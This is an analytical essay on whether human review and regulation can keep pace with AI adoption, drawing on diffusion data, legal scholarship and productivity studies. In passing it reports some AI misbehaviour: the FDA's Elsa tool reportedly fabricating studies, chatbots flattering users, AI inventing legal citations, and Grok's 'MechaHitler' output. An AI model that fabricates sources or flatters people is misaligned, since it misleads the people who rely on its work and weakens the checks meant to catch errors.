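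Better drafts should also need less checking. Lijo works out how long a careful person should spend checking a draft, given how often drafts are wrong and how serious a missed error is. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with an error that was missed. A draft with a 10% chance of error is then worth checking for about 12 minutes, and one with a 1% chance for less than a minute. Below about 0.85%, checking is not worth the time.

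So C can shrink a lot as AI improves, as long as someone knows the error rate. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding them all correct. Someone who mistakes a 10% error rate for 1% appears to save 12 minutes a draft, but loses about 33 minutes once the missed errors are counted.

Finally, the core model takes wages and verification budgets as given. A shortage of reviewers should raise their pay and attract more of them, much as the invented office moved a writer to checking. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model workers who spend the time automation saves them on their remaining tasks. If checking is one of those tasks, automation could make it more thorough. Catalini and colleagues respond that in the most expert work, wages may rise faster than experience speeds up checking. That is a serious problem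 for a hospital short of specialists, but much less so for an office that answers routine letters.

### Work that is cheaper to check than to make

It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 and 97 do. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification, and give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. People can use such an answer without understanding how the AI reached it. Catalini and colleagues contrast this with shaky verification, where people use something long before they can tell whether it is safe. Their examples include thalidomide, a drug sold before anyone had established its long-term effects, and the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis.

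Ordinary office work includes both quick and slow checks, sometimes in the same document. A reviewer can check the deadline in a letter about school appeals in seconds if the draft links to the right line of the briefing document. Without the link, the reviewer has to search for that line. Offices can therefore make some checks much faster by asking the AI for sources along with its answer, even if the AI gets no better at writing.

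Omissions are much harder to check. To find out whether an AI analysis of a planning consultation left out a serious objection, someone has to read the residents' responses, which is a large part of the original job. If checking work takes people as long as producing it, then even an AI that produces it instantly can at most double the amount of checked work they finish in the same time.

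## The argument that adoption is slow enough to govern

AI can overwhelm reviewers only where people use it to produce work, and a new technology can take decades to spread that far. The best-known case for expecting a slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but gradually enough for people and institutions to adapt. This is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it. Their view is also partly advice, since they think people can and should keep AI as a tool under human control.

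### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the building of AI from its use because the two happen at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy. It starts when people and firms adopt them and continues as organisations, laws and habits adapt. In the education department's case, the language model was the invention and the drafting tool was the innovation. Diffusion had hardly begun during the pilot. Staff would still have to make the tool part of their daily work, and managers would have to decide how long a check should take and who answers for a mistake.

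In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists what slows each stage. Researchers crowd around popular methods and neglect others. Developers find that models that can do a task don't always do it reliably. Users need time to learn, and safety worries hold them back. Organisations then have to change how they work, and legislators sometimes have to change the law.

Slow adoption can also slow the technology itself. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman highlights the essay's comparison between chess and driving. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

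The precedent for the last stage is the electrification of American factories, which Beger describes in *The Installation Trap*. Electric motors supplied 5% of factories' mechanical drive power in 1899 and 53% in 1919, yet productivity growth barely changed in those twenty years. Most owners had replaced the steam engine but kept the old floor plan, with its central shaft and belts. Productivity growth rose to 5.3% a year in the 1920s, once owners had rearranged their factories around many separate motors. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found a similar delay with steam power, whose gains came only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025).

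### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts outcomes for individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Safety was a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they may be used. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices.

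Their main example of what can go wrong is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused by infection. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, designed it to estimate each inpatient's risk every 20 minutes and warn staff when the risk was high. It did well in Epic's own tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 patients at their hospital, 2,552 of whom had developed sepsis. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the tool raised an alert for only 843 of the 2,552, and 88% of its 6,971 alerts were false, so staff had to deal with about eight alerts for each real case it caught. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the tool for their patients and had defined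 sepsis differently.

This is good evidence that hospitals should adopt such tools slowly, but it doesn't show that they do. Hundreds of hospitals were already using this one when the study appeared, as Tech Brew (2021) reported, and the Michigan researchers pointed out that nobody had yet published an independent validation. Epic could spread the tool easily because its record software already served a large share of American patients (54%, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency* recounts that the company later overhauled the tool and urged hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so oversight did catch up, but only after the tool had been used on patients for several years.

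### Control at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from any effect on society. This gives people "many points of leverage". For instance, a hospital can decline to buy a tool, or an insurer can refuse to cover its mistakes. On this view, governments can worry less about how fast laboratories improve their models.

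They also expect people to spend a growing share of their working time specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Market forces would drive this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This argument is plausible only where a business bears enough of the cost of its own errors, as Catalini, Hui and Wu's model implies.

In their September restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to get cheaper and websites to appear, and they learned as they waited. New AI capabilities reach users immediately, so people must repeatedly decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still insisted that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason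 at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with their best-known opponents, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then rapidly surpasses people. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk Magazine, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such systems within the next decade, things would no longer be normal. In the meantime, both sides opposed letting AI control critical systems on its own.

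This makes the argument more conditional than it first appeared. The original essay claimed that AI's impact would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. But that is a forecast about how AI will develop, and anyone who relies on slow adoption for safety also relies on that forecast.

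*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) keeps the central claim that people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of change, but its tone is more urgent. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. The 2026 piece calls for "dramatic institutional change" and sets out plans for regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns control of AI and the other adapting to it. Even so, slow diffusion now seems to be a safeguard only if institutions use the time to reform.

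Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They ask, for example, whether regulators could speed up drug testing so that patients benefit sooner from drugs that AI helps to discover. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but some of the bottlenecks they would like to remove also give overseers that time.

### Who sets the pace

The main rebuttal is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. To install a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software and train its doctors. A doctor can consult ChatGPT without any of this, and without telling the hospital. The rebuttal cites a study in which 76% of doctors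 used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys used different questions, which may explain some of the gap between their results, and neither measured how often doctors followed the advice. The rebuttal's point about permission holds even if the lower figure is right, because a hospital cannot use its purchasing decisions to control a tool that its doctors can open in a browser.

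The AI Futures Project also describes how Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after the company released an untested update. Software can reach millions of people before anyone has checked it. But the company also took the chatbot offline within hours, and a car maker could not withdraw a faulty model that quickly. Software that can be deployed quickly can often be withdrawn quickly too, though this only helps if somebody notices the fault before the harm has spread.

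Another objection is to the comparison with electric motors. Language models can work with the emails, documents and forms that an office already has, much as a new assistant would, and an agent that can open a browser and fill in a form doesn't require a new floor plan. Newman suggests that AI may adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to rearrange jobs around them.

This is persuasive about how easily an office can start using AI, but it makes the outlook for oversight worse. In the invented office with ten writers and one reviewer, the writers could start using AI in a morning. Moving one of them to reviewing would take a management decision, and perhaps a new job description and some training. If producing work needs little reorganisation and checking it needs much more, slow organisational change holds back checking more than output. Factory owners who kept the old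 floor plan mostly lost potential gains, but an office that keeps its old review process while its output doubles may send out many more mistakes.

Careful adopters may also lose to less careful competitors. Newman imagines start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, outcompeting everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that liability, regulation and customers' preferences will restrain such competitors. Their answer is strongest in medicine, where an injured patient can sue, and weaker for a firm whose customers never learn that a reply was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in law and scientific research, competition turns AI's productivity gains into an arms race that does society little good.

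*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, accepts most of the argument about slow diffusion in safety-critical work but objects that it is used to play down AI's eventual impact. A slow start is compatible with rapid change later, so the figures for the last two years can show how far adoption has got but cannot settle the whole dispute.

### How far adoption has got

Estimates of AI adoption are highest when they count everyone who has ever used AI at work. By March 2026, about 55% of American workers had used it for at least one of 11 work tasks, such as writing or coding, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

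Most employed American adults don't use generative AI for work in a given week, and those who do spend only a small part of their working time with it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports results from a quarterly survey of American adults aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. The share of all working hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The average user therefore works with AI for roughly a sixth of their hours, and most of the growth came from new users.

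It is hard to tell whether adoption at this pace will take decades, because the data cover less than two years and fit both linear and exponential growth. If the share of working hours that involve AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach half in about 35 years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in a little over eight years.

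Hours of use are also a poor measure of how much AI produces. The education department, for instance, expects AI to draft most of its letters in very little staff time. An agent that works overnight may add no human hours. Low hours of use are good evidence that most people's working days have not changed much, but much weaker evidence that reviewers have little AI output to check.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those regularly involved AI. They ran four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents, and concluded that adoption was "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share passed 70% in only one occupation in six and for no individual task. People with nearly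 the same job often differ in their use of AI, so a supervisor may be checking one colleague's own writing and another's lightly edited AI drafts. Bick and colleagues expect use to deepen because people who use AI for one task tend to take it up for others.

Official business surveys give even lower figures. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms were using AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. TechInformed puts the figure for the second quarter of 2026 at just over 21%, close to what firms had predicted. Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, adoption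 had grown by 68% in a year.

The gap between the shares of workers and firms using AI matters more for oversight than either share. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of firms used AI, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Part of the difference arises because large firms adopt more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) found that weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure for firms from 18% to 32%. Even if everyone in those firms used AI, they would account for only 32% of workers, nine points short of 41%. The surveys do not cover exactly the same employers, so the nine points are not a precise count of unofficial use, but they suggest that a good many people use AI at work although their employer has not adopted it, or does not know that it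 has. Such an employer is unlikely to have assigned anyone to check the results.

None of these surveys counts the firms that have reorganised around AI, which is the stage that took factory owners so long. A firm that uses AI in a single business function counts as a user, so the share that have reorganised is presumably well below a fifth. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has arrived in the workplace but that "the organizational impact has not". The survey comes from an institute attached to Glean, which sells AI for offices, so it deserves some caution, although a seller has little obvious reason to understate AI's effects.

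On this evidence Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, and their critics are right that individuals start quickly.

### Hospitals and offices

Slow adoption of AI in hospitals is weak evidence about how quickly offices will adopt it for writing letters and emails. A wrong diagnosis can kill, doctors face malpractice claims, and the FDA did not clear any AI tool for detecting sepsis until 2024. These constraints slow hospitals down but are mostly absent from office work, where few clerks need a regulator's approval to draft an email.

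Hospitals adopt AI quickly for writing. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, has introduced AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the notes, in 40 hospitals across eight states, according to ICCN's *The deployment has already happened*. So the speed of adoption varies between tasks, even within the same hospital. Bick and colleagues found the highest use in writing and in analysing and interpreting data, and the lowest in manual and face-to-face work. They think worries about liability may hold people back where that work involves care or safety.

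Adoption is harder to judge in customer service. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from the tasks they do, and Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance and modest technical skills may be the reasons. But a survey of workers can easily miss a chatbot that answers customers without involving an employee, so it may understate how much of the work AI already does.

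Offices could copy some of the checks that slow adoption in hospitals, by testing a tool before they adopt it and naming a person who is liable for its errors. That would give their reviewers time to prepare for the drafts their own staff produce with AI. It would not limit AI-assisted documents from outside, such as the complaints to Newport's council, because the people who wrote them didn't need anyone's permission to start using AI.

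## The argument that speed is the wrong diagnosis

Both the warnings about speed and the case for slow adoption compare the pace of AI with that of the people who govern it. Other critics think this comparison distracts from the real problem, but they disagree about what that problem is. Some scholars of law and of science and technology deny that law simply trails behind technology. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI damages institutions by its design. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, thinks a gap between innovation and regulation often does more good than harm.

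### Whether law lags behind

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, criticizes the familiar story of runaway technology and slow rules, which she calls the "law-lag narrative". Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply her criticism to AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). They point out that governments had published AI strategies since at least 2017, offered tax breaks and paid for research. In May 2023, for example, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI institutes. Doezema and Frahm conclude that governments shaped AI from early on, and that talk of catching up stops people from asking whether they want AI at all.

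The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, left out general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Doezema and Frahm attribute this partly to lobbying by large technology companies. If they are right, the gap that commentators described when they said ChatGPT had broken the EU's plan was partly deliberate. But legislators still had to amend the draft after millions of people had started using the product.

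Jasanoff's own work has a clearer case of people blaming slow law for a problem that had another cause. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which Jasanoff wrote with two colleagues for *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where leading biologists discussed the risks of moving genes between organisms. They concentrated on keeping dangerous organisms inside the laboratory and didn't consider what would happen when companies deliberately planted genetically modified crops. The United States later approved such crops with little public notice, and activists had to sue to enforce existing legal requirements, such as an environmental impact statement. A faster legislature would not have helped, because the law was already in place.

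Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, is more sympathetic to the idea of lag. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that the image of a race treats law and technology as two objects whose progress somebody could measure, but also finds "an important insight" in it. New technology lets people do new things, and this creates legal problems of four kinds:

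- People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity.
- Nobody may be sure how an existing rule applies. Lawyers once had to ask whether data stored in a computer counted as "writing".
- A rule may cover too much or too little, because its drafters did not have the technology in mind.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

A council's promise to answer every objection individually is a possible example of the last kind, since it may assume that objections take effort to write. Bennett Moses sets aside technologies that only make something a little faster or cheaper, because they rarely call for a direct legal response, though many such changes together may affect government budgets and law. AI drafting is hard to classify on this view, because people could always write to a council and the difficulty comes from how much more they can now write. In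 everyday office work, then, speed and volume may cause the legal problem without any new kind of conduct.

Other scholars go further and argue that most of the law people need already exists. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that from the printing press to ChatGPT, new technologies have provoked wonder, then fear, and then brittle legislation that protects established firms. Dickinson would rely on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of courts that have punished lawyers, without an AI statute, for filing briefs with citations that AI had invented.

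A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for any invented citations in it. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that the training, outputs and supply chain of generative AI all differ from the assumptions behind existing regulations. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) argues that general legal principles are not enough for systems this opaque and autonomous.

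Applying an old law takes time, even where it plainly applies. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020 under long-standing antitrust law, and the case took five years even though it needed no new legislation. The judge ruled in 2024 and decided on remedies in 2025, by which time chatbots had changed how people search. The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market* quotes the judge as saying that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case".

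This objection answers the concern about speed only if existing rules cover the new harms and somebody can enforce them before the harm is done. The examples support the first condition fairly well and the second hardly at all. If Dickinson is right, faster lawmaking is unnecessary, but inspectors, courts and reviewers still have to keep up. For example, the education department doesn't need a new law to know that it should give parents the right deadline for a school appeal, but someone has to notice when it gives the wrong one.

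### Harm by design

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, focus more on what AI does to the people who apply rules than on which rules apply. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law, medicine or journalism, which courts, hospitals and newspapers put into practice. They think AI weakens these norms even "if it is used according to its design", and they describe three ways this happens.

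When people hand over to AI the tasks that taught them their expertise, they lose that expertise and have less to teach their successors, as in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model. Hartzog and Silbey therefore see harm even when AI's output is accurate, because staff become less skilled. When the output is inaccurate, staff have to fix the errors.

The paper also argues that AI short-circuits decisions, meaning that it removes the points where somebody would have stopped to think or object. If an AI filter rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the treatment now costs more, and not be given a reason they could dispute. The paper's most dramatic example of what a person can add is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who didn't pass on a false warning of an American missile attack.

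Finally, they argue that AI isolates people, because chatbots flatter their users and replace conversations with colleagues who might disagree. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever gets it. Half came to see the sender as less capable, and 49% as less reliable. This is weak evidence that AI is harmful by design, since people would probably also think less of a colleague who sent them careless work done without AI.

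Hartzog and Silbey do not discuss whether slower deployment would help. If ordinary use does the damage, though, slowing deployment would only postpone it. They call for bright-line rules and bans on some tools, such as facial recognition for surveillance.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the paper he is answering measures AI against institutions as they ought to be. The abstract of his reply appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Many people with a legal problem cannot get a lawyer, so for them the alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Suffolk has embraced AI and that Perlman used Claude to draft the reply. Perlman's objection is still a good one, because nobody can tell whether the education department's letters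 have got worse without knowing how often clerks used to get the deadline wrong.

Hartzog and Silbey are also inconsistent about whether the harm can be avoided. They write in one place about "the current design" of AI and in another about "inevitable" effects of using it everywhere. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires their paper but thinks its critique applies to today's generative AI, not to every system people could build. If he is right, a slower rollout would leave time for better designs. For example, a tool could show the clerk the relevant rule and ask for the clerk's answer before offering its own.

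Their objection succeeds only if using AI itself causes the harm, at any pace, and neither better design nor better working habits could prevent it. Their paper makes the mechanisms plausible but has little evidence of how large the effects are. One study they rely on asked workers how much mental effort they thought they were saving, which does not show that a profession has decayed.

Even if Hartzog and Silbey are right, speed still matters. They say that institutions adapt slowly and that more use of AI does more harm, so faster adoption would do more damage before legislators could pass the bans they want. Horwitz, who traces the decline of institutions to well before AI, calls the technology "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". Hartzog and Silbey's objection does mean that oversight isn't safe just because reviewers can keep up, since an office could check every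 letter on time and still have nobody left who understands the rules.

### When a gap is useful

In an essay that the Technology Liberation Front (2018) republished, Thierer accepts that technology outpaces regulation and that the gap is widening. Thierer's reasons are that digital inventions build on one another, that the public quickly comes to expect them, and that American government has become too cluttered with old rules to adapt. Supporters of innovation may see this as a "pacing benefit", and Thierer thinks they are broadly right because innovation has done so much to make lives longer and richer.

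One reason to wait is that regulators will know more later, a point familiar from the Collingridge dilemma. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* adds that an early rule may govern a technology that soon disappears. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) compares regulation to what economists call a real option, a decision that someone can make now or put off until they know more.

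A hypothetical example shows when delaying regulation is better than acting now. Suppose a new tool has a 50% chance of causing £30 million of harm, and a rule that would prevent the harm costs £10 million. Acting now is worth £5 million on average (half of £30 million, minus £10 million). If regulators wait a year to find out whether the tool is harmful, they pay for the rule only when they need it. If £24 million of the harm is still preventable by then, waiting is worth £7 million on average (half of the £14 million left after paying for the rule). But if the harm spreads so fast that only £12 million is still preventable, waiting is worth £1 million. Waiting is better in this example only if more than £20 million of the harm, two-thirds of the total, remains preventable, so the case for letting regulation lag also depends on speed.

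Thierer's examples suggest that slow oversight does little harm in some cases but not in others. The Justice Department tried to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, but while the case dragged on, rival browsers did much to weaken the company's dominance, so the delay did little harm. Thierer also quotes an FDA official on the hundreds of "rogue" clinics then selling stem cell treatments: "We simply don't have the bandwidth to go after all of them at once." Patients at those clinics gained little from the lack of enforcement. Jasanoff's *Governing innovation* (2009) gives a larger counterexample, the complex debt securities that banks sold with little regulation before the financial crisis.

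Regulation can also harm people, and drug approval is the usual example. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in both the United States and Europe, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and that many are unsafe. AI may soon find many more and better candidates, and without reform it would "jam or overload this system".

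This is a forecast, and Amodei doesn't estimate how many more candidates there would be. But a backlog grows whenever candidates arrive faster than an agency can assess them. Suppose an agency can assess 50 a year and 75 start to arrive. After four years, 100 would be waiting, and a new one would wait two years for assessment. If that drug could save 1,000 lives a year, 2,000 people it could have saved would die during the wait. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people an unapproved drug would have saved, whereas the victims of a bad drug such as thalidomide are known.

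Nobody learns anything from waiting in a queue, so removing the wait doesn't reduce safety. But doctors use the time in a clinical trial to find out what the drug does to patients. Amodei would shorten some of this time too, by having regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity or dosage in place of some experiments. That is reasonable if the predictions prove reliable, but the FDA's own experience is a reason for caution. Hartzog and Silbey cite reports from its employees that Elsa, an AI system the agency uses, had fabricated studies.

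In Amodei's example, too, AI produces work faster than reviewers can assess it. The example looks different because drugs need approval before sale, so an overloaded reviewer delays good drugs. Where work can go out without proper approval, as letters can, an overloaded reviewer lets bad work through. The drug case is therefore not a general reason to welcome weak oversight, and Amodei doesn't treat it as one. He wants binding tests for AI models as well as faster approval for what they help discover.

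Thierer's defence of the gap would answer the concern about speed if the harms stayed small, visible and reversible while governments waited. That may be true of many office tools. Thierer concedes that some technologies could do enough harm to need regulatory oversight, and would rely on "soft law", such as industry standards and official guidance, for the rest. AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* adds that regulators who try to oversee everything will soon be overwhelmed. If both are right, regulators need to choose which technologies to oversee, and speed remains a problem in overseeing those.

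### How the objections conflict

A critic of the argument from speed cannot combine all these objections, because some of them conflict. Thierer's objection depends on a real gap between technology and law, since that gap gives inventors their freedom, while Jasanoff thinks it is misleading to picture law as lagging behind. Thierer also sees soft law as a flexible way to govern, whereas Doezema and Frahm report the accusation that companies use such voluntary principles to put off binding rules.

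Writers who agree that existing law matters still disagree about what to do. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology alone, which is close to Thierer's position. Jasanoff concludes that the public should have a say much earlier, including over whether to develop a technology at all. Hartzog and Silbey would agree with Jasanoff on this, but their description of AI's effects as inevitable is hard to reconcile with her view that societies shape their technologies.

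The sharpest conflict is over the courts. Dickinson trusts judges to fit old principles to new cases, which requires experienced people who give reasons and sometimes change their minds. Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to erode those abilities. If they are right, the common law will become less reliable as judges and lawyers come to depend on AI, even if every case finishes on time.

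## How much faster writing, customer service and data analysis have become

The education department expects its drafting tool to cut half an hour's work to about a minute. Researchers who have timed people using AI usually find much smaller gains, seldom more than 40%. This is partly because the department's forecast covers only the drafting, whereas most studies time the whole task, including any reading and editing. Many of the best experiments also tested models from 2023 or earlier, which were far weaker than today's, but they are still useful as a record of what people do when given a finished draft.

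### Writing

The best-known experiment on writing took place in early 2023 and used GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. People without it took 27 minutes on average, and people with it took 11 minutes, or 40%, less. Professionals from the same occupations, who didn't know which people had used ChatGPT, graded that group's work 18% higher.

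The improvement in quality came mainly from people who had done badly on the first task. Those who had done well kept their grades and finished about ten minutes sooner. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger than these averages, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and some people who weren't offered it did.

The ChatGPT group spent very little of the remaining time checking the output. A third handed in the first draft unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and most for two minutes or less. Their work scored no better than raw ChatGPT output.

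Skipping the edit was therefore sensible in this experiment, but the tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular organisation. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the savings in real jobs, so their 40% is best treated as the gain on generic writing where a wrong date does no harm. A gain of that size would still matter if the texts did need checking, because in the hypothetical office with ten writers it produced more text than the single reviewer could handle.

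The gain from using AI to write varies greatly with the type of text. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI reliably speeds up writing but does not always improve it. In one experiment it cites, law students with GPT-4 took 22% less time on realistic work such as a contract or a client memo. *Evaluation of Task Specific Productivity Improvements* (2024) reports a test in which an AI assistant improved the performance of 63 Trane Technologies employees by 69% when they summarised a text but by only 3.3% when they wrote an email. The sample is small, but the contrast is plausible, because explaining to an assistant what a short email should say can take nearly as long as writing it.

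Savings on email look larger over a whole week. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a large workplace study by Dillon and colleagues, in which regular users of an AI tool spent 31% less time on email. That includes time spent reading email, which the Trane result suggests AI helps with more than writing. Individual work sped up, but the time people spent consulting one another in meetings did not change significantly over the six months of the study.

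The Trane study also warns that AI may make emails and reports longer, and so slower to read. If so, the extra reading time offsets some of the time writers save, and a study that times only writers won't measure it.

### Customer service

Companies log every customer service chat, which makes it easier to measure the effect of AI on real work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers as a large software company gradually gave them an AI assistant. It suggested replies, which the workers could send, change or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems an hour. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so the researchers compared each worker's change in performance with that of colleagues who did not yet have it. A small randomized pilot in August 2020 gave similar results.

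The average chat length fell only 8.5%, from 43 minutes to about 39. On its own, that would let a worker handle about 9% more chats an hour. Much of the remaining gain came from workers keeping more chats open at once. Satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed, so customers do not seem to have suffered on average.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more an hour than before, and the share of problems they resolved and their customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may distract good workers, or lead them to accept its suggestion when they could have thought of a better reply.

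A later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a much smaller gain in speed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, who handled about 2.56 million chats. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access to it cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes.

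One reason is that workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have cut the time to identify the problem by 27.6%, but the total chat time by only 4.1%. Much of a chat consists of steps the assistant did not speed up, such as contacting the seller or getting approval for the solution.

Customers gave the assisted workers slightly higher ratings, but were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. Speed and ratings alone would therefore suggest that the service had improved, even though it was solving no more problems than before. The fifth of workers whom customers had rated best before the trial got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. These workers also spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly when they used it.

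Both studies kept a person in every chat. If a chatbot handles a chat alone, the company saves all of the staff time, but nobody checks the answer before the customer relies on it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and that customers now resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant. More than a year passed between the two announcements, long enough for the assistant to handle a great many chats before the company changed course.

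The share of chats that a bot closes is also a poor measure of how many problems it solves. On Alibaba's platform, 38% of chats with a human worker led to another contact about the same problem within three days. Many customers whose chats a bot closes may also make contact again, and some may have given up.

### Data analysis

Of the three uses, data analysis is the one where a fast answer can most easily be wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment run with Boston Consulting Group on 758 of its consultants. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 realistic creative and analytical tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it.

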